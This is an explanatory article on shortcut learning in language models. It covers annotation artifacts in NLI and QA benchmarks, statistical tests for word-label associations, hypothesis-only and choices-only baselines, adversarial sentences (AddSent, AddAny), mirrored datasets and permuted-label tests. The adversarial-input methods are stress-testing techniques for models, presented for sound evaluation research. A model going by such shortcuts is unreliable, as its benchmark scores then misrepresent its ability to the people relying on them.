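# Shortcut learning in language models and the test of permuting training labels

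## Shortcuts, benchmarks and two meanings of robustness

Shortcut learning is a trained model's tendency to score well on a test by using surface patterns that accompany the right answers, without performing the intended task. Language models are prone to it. Researchers look for it by searching datasets for words that predict the label, adding misleading sentences to the input, deleting or scrambling the input, or training a model on deliberately wrong labels. The wrong-label test is the hardest of these to interpret. A model that learns from bad labels and still does well on clean test questions may be succeeding without performing the task, or it may have averaged out the errors, which is desirable.

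### From pretraining to a benchmark score

A language model learns in stages. In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict words in a very large body of text. Chatbots learn to predict the next word, while BERT, the Google model at the center of much early work on shortcuts, learned to predict hidden words in a sentence. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the answers. In fine-tuning, researchers train the network further on labeled examples of a single task, such as reviews marked positive or negative. They usually add a small output layer that turns the network's internal state into one of the permitted labels, then adjust the weights, batch by batch, to bring the outputs closer to the labels in the data. Very large models can often skip this stage. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues,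 2022) describes how a prompt with instructions and perhaps a few worked examples can replace it. Prompting doesn't change the weights.

A benchmark is a set of examples with reference answers, which researchers use to compare models. They fine-tune each model on one part, the training set, and report its score on another, the held-out or test set, which the model has not seen. This reveals memorization, because a network that has only stored its training examples fails on new ones.

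That safeguard doesn't catch shortcuts that come from how the data was collected. Researchers usually collect one pool of data and split it at random, so both parts come from the same distribution (they are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.) and share any quirks of the collection. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) gives an example from Urdu fake-news detection. In one corpus, the fake articles average 117 words and the real ones 35, because real breaking news tends to arrive as short wire dispatches and fabricated stories as longer opinion pieces. After a random 80/20 split, the rule "long means fake" works as well on the test set as on the training set, so the test score doesn't reveal the shortcut. On a second corpus, where both classes average about 160 or 170 words, the fine-tuned model labeled 99.7% of the articles fake. This is what the length rule would predict,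 but the two corpora also differ in topic, so length may not fully explain the result.

Researchers call an unintended pattern in a dataset an artifact if it comes from how the dataset was made and lets a model predict the label without doing the task.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

Unlike an artifact, which is a property of data, a shortcut is a property of a model. It is a decision rule that works on the benchmark's data but fails when the surface pattern changes and the intended task stays the same. This definition follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which starts from all rules that map inputs to outputs. Only some of these rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on an i.i.d. test set; the others overfit. Among the rules that pass the test set, the intended one also works on out-of-distribution data, while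 shortcuts fail there.

In their toy example, a small network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can therefore separate them, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. All three rules would score equally well on images like the training ones, so testing on those images could not have shown which rule the network had learned. The training data also contained nothing to indicate which rule people wanted.

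Du and colleagues say that a model takes shortcuts when it relies heavily on features that predict the label in the training distribution but not outside it. For language, they list particular words (such as "never" as a sign of contradiction), word overlap between two texts, the position of the answer in a passage, and writing style. The usual comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to do simple intellectual tasks but was responding to involuntary cues from its handler. A model with a shortcut likewise gives right answers as long as the cue is there.

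Geirhos and colleagues recommend that, by default, researchers not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut is enough to explain its score. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model has the ability, but it doesn't establish whether a shortcut produced the score. Testing that requires changing the input or the training data and seeing what happens to the answers.

### Two tasks and how to score them

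Much of this research uses one of two tasks. One is natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". This pair comes from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed about 2,500 online crowd workers photo captions without the photos and asked them to write three new captions for each photo: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still uses SNLI, along with its successor MultiNLI, to evaluate large language models.

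The writing procedure also produces the artifacts. Workers can make a caption false by adding "not", or keep it true by changing "dogs" to "animals", as the example in their instructions did. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named these patterns "annotation artifacts" in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Bowman and colleagues had kept each caption in only one of the training, development and test sets, which prevents test premises from appearing in training, but the same pool of workers wrote for all three sets. The distinction between artifact and evidence is not always clear. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing the easy examples would also remove real inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal".

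In extractive question answering, the model gets a passage and a question and must mark the span, or stretch of the passage, that answers the question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) has 107,785 question-answer pairs, written by crowd workers, on 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the right span for the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The split into training and test data is random, by article.

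Scoring NLI is easy: accuracy is the percentage of pairs that get the right label. Spans need something more forgiving. SQuAD reports exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, alongside F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that the model found, and

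F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough". SQuAD's scoring ignores articles, so the reference has four words. Precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4, so F1 is about 67%, while the exact match score is zero. In classification tasks, precision and recall count examples of a class instead of words.

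These scores are hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the score a model can get without learning anything about the inputs. Chance is 33.3% with three equally common labels and 50% with two. When some labels are more common than others, a better baseline is the score from always giving the most common one. For one comparison, Bowman and colleagues merged SNLI's neutral and contradiction labels into a single "non-entailment" label, which raised that baseline to 66% on the same sentences. An accuracy of 60% is therefore well above the baseline on the three-label version of SNLI but below it on the two-label version. SQuAD has many possible spans per question, so random guessing gets 1.3% exact match and 4.3% F1 on the test set.

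### Robust to what?

A language model is usually called robust if it keeps its answer when its input changes in a way that does not matter. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) call a change semantics-preserving if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. Typos, extra spaces and rewording qualify. Models are still not fully robust to such changes. Character-level typos alone lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model of late 2025, by roughly 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

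The same standard applies to training. Real datasets contain mislabeled examples, and one branch of research tries to train accurate models on them anyway. In *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020) discard training examples whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbors. In this research, a high score after training on damaged labels is the goal.

Other changes remove information the task requires, so a model should no longer be able to answer. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, distinguish changes that preserve the label, changes that alter it in a controlled way (such as negating a hypothesis), and "destructive" changes, after which no label applies. For example, a hypothesis whose words have been sorted alphabetically is no longer a sentence, so the premise can neither entail nor contradict it. They argue that on such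 inputs a reliable model's answers should match its original ones no more often than chance, and its confidence should fall to about 1/N for N labels. A high score on these inputs is therefore a warning sign, and *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, applies the same logic to current benchmarks by giving strong models the answer options without the question.

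Vision researchers encountered this earlier. Jacobsen, Behrmann and Papernot found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that training a classifier to ignore small harmless changes can make it more likely to ignore changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls such classifiers "overly-robust". *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad evaluation, covers both stability under harmless edits and sensitivity to edits that change the right answer.

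A model's robustness to a change is good if the change doesn't matter to the task, as with a typo, and bad if it does, as with a missing premise. Whether wrong training labels matter depends on how many there are and how they were made wrong.

### Permuted, random and flipped labels

In The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019), Benjamin Heinzerling suggested a routine check for datasets: relabel ten percent of the instances at random, then all of them, and compare the scores. He concluded that if the score hardly changes, the model probably learned nothing interesting about the task. But with ten percent random labels, a sound learner's score should barely change. With all labels random, no learner can learn the task from them, so a score above chance has to come from somewhere else, such as pretraining.

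Researchers also damage labels in different ways, and the differences matter. The table illustrates them with four pairs from SNLI. Permuted labels are the existing labels shuffled among the pairs. Random labels are drawn anew, with each of the three labels equally likely. Flipped labels follow a fixed rule in which entailment becomes contradiction, contradiction becomes neutral, and neutral becomes entailment.

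| Premise | Hypothesis | True label | Permuted | Random | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | entailment | neutral | entailment | contradiction |
| A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people. | A man is driving down a lonely road. | contradiction | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella. | A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella. | neutral | contradiction | entailment | entailment |
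| A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | The man is sleeping. | contradiction | entailment | neutral | neutral |
| *Information about the true label* | | *all* | *none* | *none* | *all* |

The race car and sleeping man examples are both contradictions. Flipping gives every contradiction in the dataset the same new label, so a model can learn the task perfectly from flipped labels and get only the label names wrong. It would score near zero on a clean test, far below chance, but anyone who knows the flipping rule could translate its answers back. Permuting and random drawing give the two examples different labels, and nothing in the sentences explains the difference.

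Shuffling keeps the label counts at one entailment, one neutral and two contradictions. The random column has three entailments and no contradictions, and in a large dataset random labels would be split about evenly among the three classes, whatever the original counts were. A model trained on permuted data can therefore still learn the most common label, and always predicting that label gives 66% accuracy on the merged version of SNLI.

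Shuffling or randomly redrawing labels leaves some of them correct by chance, as with the race car in the shuffle and the soccer game in the random draw. Redrawing a share *p* of the labels uniformly from *K* options makes only a share *p*(1 − 1/*K*) wrong, so "10% random labels" in a three-way task means about 6.7% errors. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, keep the labels that are correct by chance. Forcing every replacement to differ from the original would leak information about the true label, because a label that is certain to be wrong rules out one option. With three balanced labels, identifying the true one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Ruling out one option leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the wrong label still provides about 0.585 bits. With only two labels, a label that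 is certain to be wrong fully reveals the true one.

The terms vary from paper to paper. Bahri and colleagues use "flip" for replacing a label with one drawn at random from the others, and "hard flip" for a fixed mapping between labels, which they apply half the time. They describe that mapping as a permutation of the labels, meaning that it swaps label names rather than shuffling labels among examples.

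After a complete shuffle of the training labels, neither the meaning of a pair nor any artifact in it predicts its label. Hypotheses containing "not", for example, now make up about the same share of entailment pairs as of contradiction pairs. By contrast, deleting the premise removes the task but leaves the hypothesis's artifacts in place. A model that relies on those artifacts should still perform quite well without the premise, but it can learn no more from fully permuted labels than a model that does the task.

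## Finding label clues in the dataset itself

Researchers can look for artifacts before they train any model on the full task. They can count which words go with which labels, or hide part of every example and see how well a classifier still does. Both methods examine the data, so researchers need a separate test to find out whether a trained model relies on these clues.

### How writing to order leaves clues

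Crowd workers who write many photo captions to order soon find quick ways to do it. Gururangan and colleagues identified several from the hypotheses in SNLI. To write something true, workers made the premise vaguer, replacing "guitar" with "instrument" or an exact number with "some" or "at least". To write something that might be true, they added a detail the photo couldn't confirm, often a cause or a purpose, which made "because" a sign of the neutral label. To write something false, they negated the premise or wrote that the people in it were sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock while talking to two men. The entailed hypothesis contains the phrase "at least three people". In the neutral one, she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and in the contradiction, she doesn't take money for any of them.

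Other clues are less obvious. The word "cat" signals contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs. Neutral hypotheses have a median length of nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers apparently just deleted words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

The individual examples can still be correct. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) gives the example "Nobody is in a pool," which contradicts a caption about a boy in a pool. The problem is that the dataset lacks hypotheses with "nobody" that are true or merely possible. Román Jaimes found the phrase "nobody is" 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, always in contradictions.

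Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve this. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained classifiers on hypotheses from three datasets that language models wrote, and found clues to the label there too. The classifiers worked much better on hypotheses from other language models than on the ones people wrote for SNLI, so the models may share habits that differ from people's.

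### Scoring a single word

*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that the word "nobody" appears in 2,381 SNLI training pairs, of which 2,368 are labeled as contradictions and 13 have another label. If the word had nothing to do with the label, about 794 of the pairs would be contradictions.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, turned such counts into a statistical test. Let *n* be the number of examples that contain the word, *p̂* the share of them with a given label, and *p₀* the share expected if all labels were equally likely, which is 1/3 for SNLI. Then

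z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

The numerator is how far the observed share departs from the uniform one, and the denominator is the typical size of such a departure by luck alone. For "nobody" and contradiction, *p̂* is 2,368/2,381, or 0.9945, so

z = (0.9945 − 0.3333) / √(0.2222 / 2,381) ≈ 0.6612 / 0.00966 ≈ 68.

If we were testing only one word, a z above about 2 would look suspicious. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so some will exceed 2 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their 1% significance level by 28,000, which raises the threshold to about 5.

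The statistic depends on both how unevenly a word is spread across the labels and how often it occurs. A word that appears five times, always with the same label, has a z of only 3.2 and doesn't pass. The phrase "man is" appears 56,721 times in Román Jaimes's counts, and although only 36% of those examples are contradictions, barely more than a third, its z is about 13. Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares a label's share among examples containing the word with its share overall. When labels are balanced, that ranking depends only on the unevenness, so it needs an arbitrary correction to keep out rare words and gives little weight to small imbalances that are backed by many examples. The formula also works for other features, and Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language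 Inference Datasets*, applied it to word pairs, hypothesis length and the overlap between the two sentences.

Collecting more data in the same way makes the problem easier to detect and no smaller. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of a biased writer. Suppose a task has two labels and a certain word is equally common with both. Each time the writer thinks of an example with that word and the second label, the writer throws it away with probability *r*. The first label's share among the surviving examples with the word is then

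0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

When *r* = 0.1, the share is 52.6% however many examples the writer produces, but the z-statistic grows with the square root of *n*, from about 0.5 at 100 examples to 5 at roughly 9,000. A larger dataset from the same workers will therefore show more artifacts.

### When a word is real evidence

The choice of *p₀* depends on an assumption about language. Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as one in which no feature on its own carries any information about the label, and they argue that language understanding tasks should be treated this way. Their example is the word "amazing" in a movie review. Reviews containing it tend to be positive, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and wouldn't judge the review by that word alone. They think the correlation reflects how people write reviews,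 and that a test of understanding has to remove it.

The assumption is easy to accept for NLI, because the label describes a relation between two sentences, and "nobody" in one of them doesn't settle that relation. It is much more debatable for sentiment, because "amazing" usually expresses what the label records. Gardner and colleagues concede that using the correlation makes sense for anyone who only wants a system that sorts reviews accurately. A more general objection is that language data can't be made free of such correlations. Serrano and colleagues decline to describe their own method as removing bias, citing Schwartz and Stanovsky's (2022) argument that natural language data is always biased to some extent.

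The researchers weighted the training examples to make thousands of words less predictive of the label, then retrained their models on the reweighted data. The models still did better on examples where a word came with its usual label than on those where it didn't. The weighting had also strengthened the link between some two-word phrases and the labels, so the models could still get the same clues from those phrases.

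A high z is therefore good evidence that a word and a label are associated in a dataset. Calling the word an artifact also requires an argument that the task gives no reason for the association.

### Reading only the hypothesis

Counting words one at a time misses clues that lie in combinations of words. A partial-input baseline uses a classifier to search for them. Researchers remove part of every example, train a new model on what remains, and evaluate it on test examples cut down in the same way. In NLI they usually remove the premise, which leaves a single sentence with a label such as "contradiction" and should leave no way to tell what it contradicts.

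Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier whose only input is the words and word pairs in a text. On SNLI it labeled 67.0% of hypotheses correctly, against 34.3% for a baseline that always gives the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the same baseline. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar experiment on ten datasets, run at about the same time, using a neural network that processes the words in order. The network beat the baseline on six of the ten. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, on six of their datasets.

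| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best published, full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote them for a given label | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | People wrote them for a given label | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences; people labeled the pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions; people labeled the pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |
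| FN+ | Software swapped words in existing sentences | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |

Compared with always guessing the most common label, the network gains most on the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote on request. Its accuracy is twice as high on SNLI and more than 50% higher on MultiNLI. The gains on FN+ and SPR show that clues can also have other sources. In FN+, the word swaps used to make many of the "not entailed" examples produced broken English, such as "That is the way the system creations". The network seems to have used grammar as a clue. Of 50 hypotheses that it correctly labeled entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labeled not entailed.

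The hypotheses in SPR assert properties of the people and things in a sentence. The network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", but anyone could do the same without the premise, because experts are sentient and campaigns aren't. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different category of bias, since it comes from facts about the world rather than from how the dataset was built. Still, the network scored 86.6% without the premise, above the best published result with it, so a high score on SPR is weak evidence that a model can relate two sentences.

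More recently, Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, twice on SNLI. The model scored 89.4% when trained with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. Chance is 33.3%, so the model achieved about half of its above-chance accuracy without the premise.

A model given both sentences doesn't necessarily get half its score this way. To investigate, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" examples, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabeled. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on its hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that, but a model that only followed fastText's rule would have scored zero on the hard examples, and all three models scored about 70%. Some of those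 examples may also be hard for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

Training only on the hard examples doesn't fully solve the problem either. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in neutral and entailed examples and becomes a clue that the label isn't contradiction.

### Why a failed baseline does not clear a dataset

A dataset can be flawed even if a hypothesis-only model scores at chance on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two altered versions of SNLI to show why.

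For the first, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" now appears once with the premise "Entailment" and the label entailment, and likewise for neutral and contradiction. A hypothesis-only model gets the same sentence with three different answers, so it can't beat chance. A model with the full input can score 100% by copying the label from the premise, without comparing any sentences.

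A premise-only baseline would expose that trick at once, so the second version hides the label from both baselines. It adds one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the pair determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
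| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. A in the premise is therefore compatible with all three labels, as is B in the hypothesis, but the two together determine the label. The original sentences remain, so a hypothesis-only model can still use words like "nobody", but the code doesn't help it. In a stripped-down version with only these nine pairs, both partial-input baselines score at chance, while a full model can be perfect.

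Nobody builds a benchmark like that, so Feng and colleagues also looked for a natural case. They trained BERT on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. When they added the last noun of the premise to each hypothesis, accuracy rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. In one of those examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". In several of the nearest training examples, a child smiles at a camera and the hypothesis has a child crying, and all of these are labeled contradictions. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the single noun looks useless to a person. It could also be seen as a fact about the world, since people tend to smile for photographs, and in that respect it resembles the sentient experts in SPR. In either case, the model didn't need what the premise said about the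 boy, and the hypothesis-only baseline had missed the clue.

The same weakness affects datasets filtered with such baselines. SWAG, a multiple-choice test, uses wrong answers selected to fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, given the full input, then solved the test easily. A baseline can show that a clue exists, but its failure rules out only the clues that this particular model could find in the part of the input it saw.

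### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Many benchmarks for large language models are multiple-choice exams rather than NLI datasets. In these exams, the partial input is the list of choices. No training is needed, because a prompt can leave out the question.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models answer choices without the questions, along with a few worked examples in the same format. The choices came from ARC (school science), MMLU and HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning). In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model did significantly better than always picking the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote that test's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the difference in style may reveal the answer.

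They then tested three explanations:

- **Memory.** The models might have met the test items in training. The researchers showed them the question with four identical copies of the right answer, with blank choices or with none, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. Scores stayed close to the baseline. This makes exact memorization unlikely, although it wouldn't catch a model that had seen the items with the choices in another order.
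- **Suspicious wording.** Some choices might look right or wrong on their own. When the models judged each choice separately, they did worse on ARC and MMLU than when they saw all four together, so they must have been comparing the choices, for example by looking for an odd one out.
- **Guessing the question.** The researchers asked each model to write the question that best fitted the choices and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU this worked about as well as the plain choices-only prompt. They checked 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and picked the right choice. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the real one.

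The last result can be used to defend the models, because working out the question from the answer choices takes knowledge of the subject, which seems different from noticing the word "nobody". But the guessed questions didn't account for all of the choices-only accuracy, and Balepur and colleagues didn't rule out cruder clues.

Newer models do better still. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 of them, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions. Such models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers sorted 180 of these texts by strategy. In some, the model used a shallow trick, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often it recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the question. On ARC, guessed questions matched the real ones in 83% of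 cases where the model got the item right and 9% where it got it wrong.

This is suggestive, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, and the researchers couldn't rule out contamination, meaning that test items were in the training data. Changing the item gives stronger evidence. One question was which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, a Gemini model picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is equally correct, the model got it wrong.

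Guessing the question is a more legitimate way to pass the test than that, but it too fails as soon as someone asks a different question about the same four choices. The result doesn't establish that the models ignore the question when they have it. On ARC and MMLU they score far higher with the question than without it, and Balepur and colleagues cite Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), who found that an NLI model can succeed on partial input and still be competent at the full task.

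The distinction affects how benchmark makers should treat suspect items. *BenchMarker* reports that models score much higher on items they can also answer from the choices alone, but slightly lower on items it flags as containing shortcuts. Removing every item that a model can answer without the question would therefore remove different items from the ones that need fixing. Such filtering may not work for long either. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) revisits the problem seen in *SWAG*, examining how far other models can still answer legal exam items without the question after those items were screened against one model.

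### From a pattern in the data to a pattern in the model

Researchers have to look at a model's answers to find out whether it uses a clue. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI and left the other sentence empty. Words with a high z for a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 points on average, compared with low-z words. This is direct evidence that the words influence the model, but one-word inputs are so unnatural that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

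*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) edits whole sentences instead. Its system first has a language model read unlabeled examples and propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. It keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the trained classifier predicts that label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. For each pattern that passes, a language model rewrites real examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second model checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by more than 3 points, and the drop is statistically significant, the system counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.

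On MultiNLI, the search yielded ten patterns. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, used six. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability for contradiction by about 8 points. Removing a large word overlap between the premise and hypothesis lowered its probability for entailment by up to 15 points. Three patterns that combine a negation or an absolute term in the hypothesis with particular words in the premise affected BERT but had no reliable effect on RoBERTa. Counting words and labels could not have predicted this difference, because both models learned from the same data.

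The tenth pattern pairs "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest link to its label of the ten, but neither model passed the test for it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. The RoBERTa results support that conclusion better than this pattern does. The average drop for the tenth pattern was 7.4 points, about as large as for some patterns that passed, so it must have failed on statistical significance. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to tell whether the models use it.

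They also ran the system on movie reviews, where it found words such as "stupid" and "excellent" that predict the label well. Of the 13 patterns they could test across two datasets, BERT used none by their criterion, and the average change was under 1 point. They explain that these words correlate with the label because the words express what the task measures. A rewrite has to keep the review's sentiment, so if "stupid" is removed, something else in the text must still convey the criticism, and a model that responds to the criticism will give the same answer. The test therefore separates dependence on a particular word from dependence on its meaning, which the z-statistic can't do. However, the sentiment result comes from one training run of one model, and the method can only find patterns that fit into a line of code. When several patterns occur in the same example, the system also removes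 them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes.

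## Adversarial sentences and challenge sets

Ravuru and Srivastava removed a suspected clue from an example and checked whether the model's answer changed. Other researchers leave the clue in and make it point to the wrong answer. Some add an adversarial sentence, which doesn't change the right answer but should mislead a model that relies on the clue. Others build a challenge set, a collection of test items on which a suspected shortcut fails. Neither method changes the task, so a model that does it without the shortcut should score about as well as before.

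### Distracting sentences in question answering

Many SQuAD questions have an easy shortcut: find a sentence that shares words with the question, and pick something of the right type from it, such as a person or a date. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built sentences to catch models that do this. Their procedure, AddSent, writes a sentence that resembles the question without answering it, and attaches it to the end of the passage. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows:

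1. Software changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. There are 26 types, each with one fixed fake answer, which in this case is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
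4. Five crowd workers each correct the grammar. Three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.

If several versions survive, AddSent tries them all on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models, whose average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Part of that fall comes from scoring each model on the worst of several added sentences. With one approved sentence added at random, the average was about 47%. People were affected much less. Their F1 was 92.6% on the original passages, 89.2% with a random added sentence, and 79.5% in AddSent's worst case, though a person who answers five versions of a question has more chances to make a mistake.

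The models' wrong answers are better evidence than the size of the drop in their scores. One question about a Super Bowl passage asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. A model that had answered correctly switched to Jeff Dean after a sentence was added saying that a quarterback of that name had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When Jia and Liang's four main models went from exactly right to wrong, the new answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of one model's failures and found only one in which someone could take the added sentence as an answer to the question.

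They call this weakness "overstability", because the models treat two sentences as equivalent even though a changed word gives them different meanings. Word matching would explain both the weakness and the cases where the models resisted the adversarial sentence, since they seem to have chosen the real sentence when it matched the question more closely. Of the questions one model still got right, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong.

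A second procedure, AddAny, lowers scores further but is harder to interpret. It searches for any ten words, grammatical or not, that lower a particular model's score, and it cut the average F1 of the four main models to 6.7%. But the word strings were largely specific to the model they were found for. Strings found for one version of the BiDAF model reduced its F1 to 4.8%, while the other three models still scored between 46.4% and 60.5%. AddSent's sentences transferred much better, as one would expect if the models share a shortcut.

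### Mirroring the clue words

Adding text works when the answer is a span in a passage. For a task with two fixed choices, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) describes a way to make every clue in the choices useless at once. Each item in the task has a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. The reason supports the claim under one warrant and the opposite claim under the other. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

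BERT's best run scored 77.0%, close to the 79.8% average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the task requires background knowledge about topics like search engines and monopolies, and BERT had only 1,210 training examples.

They found that the word "not" was a clue. In 64% of the items it appears in only one of the two warrants, and picking that warrant is right 61% of the time. That is not nearly enough to explain 77%, and on the test items alone the rule was right only 52% of the time. But there were many other clues, including "is", "do" and "cannot". To measure their combined effect, the researchers trained BERT on partial inputs:

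| Input | Best run, % | Median run, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0 | 71.2 |
| Warrants only | 71.2 | 67.5 |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0 | 57.4 |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2 | 50.3 |

Niven and Kao take the 71% that BERT reached with the warrants alone, add the gains from the reason (about four points) and the claim (about two), and conclude that clues account for all of BERT's 77%. This addition is doubtful because it uses only the best runs. In the median run, BERT did worse with the reason or the claim added than with the warrants alone. The two gains also need not add up in a model that has both.

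The mirrored dataset is stronger evidence. For every item, the researchers added a copy with the claim negated and the answer swapped. The copy of the Google item claims that Google is a harmful monopoly, and its correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Because each warrant is correct in one version and incorrect in the other, a model that uses only the warrants will choose the same one both times and score exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original data and tested on the mirrored set, scored 53.3% in its best run and 50.5% in its median run.

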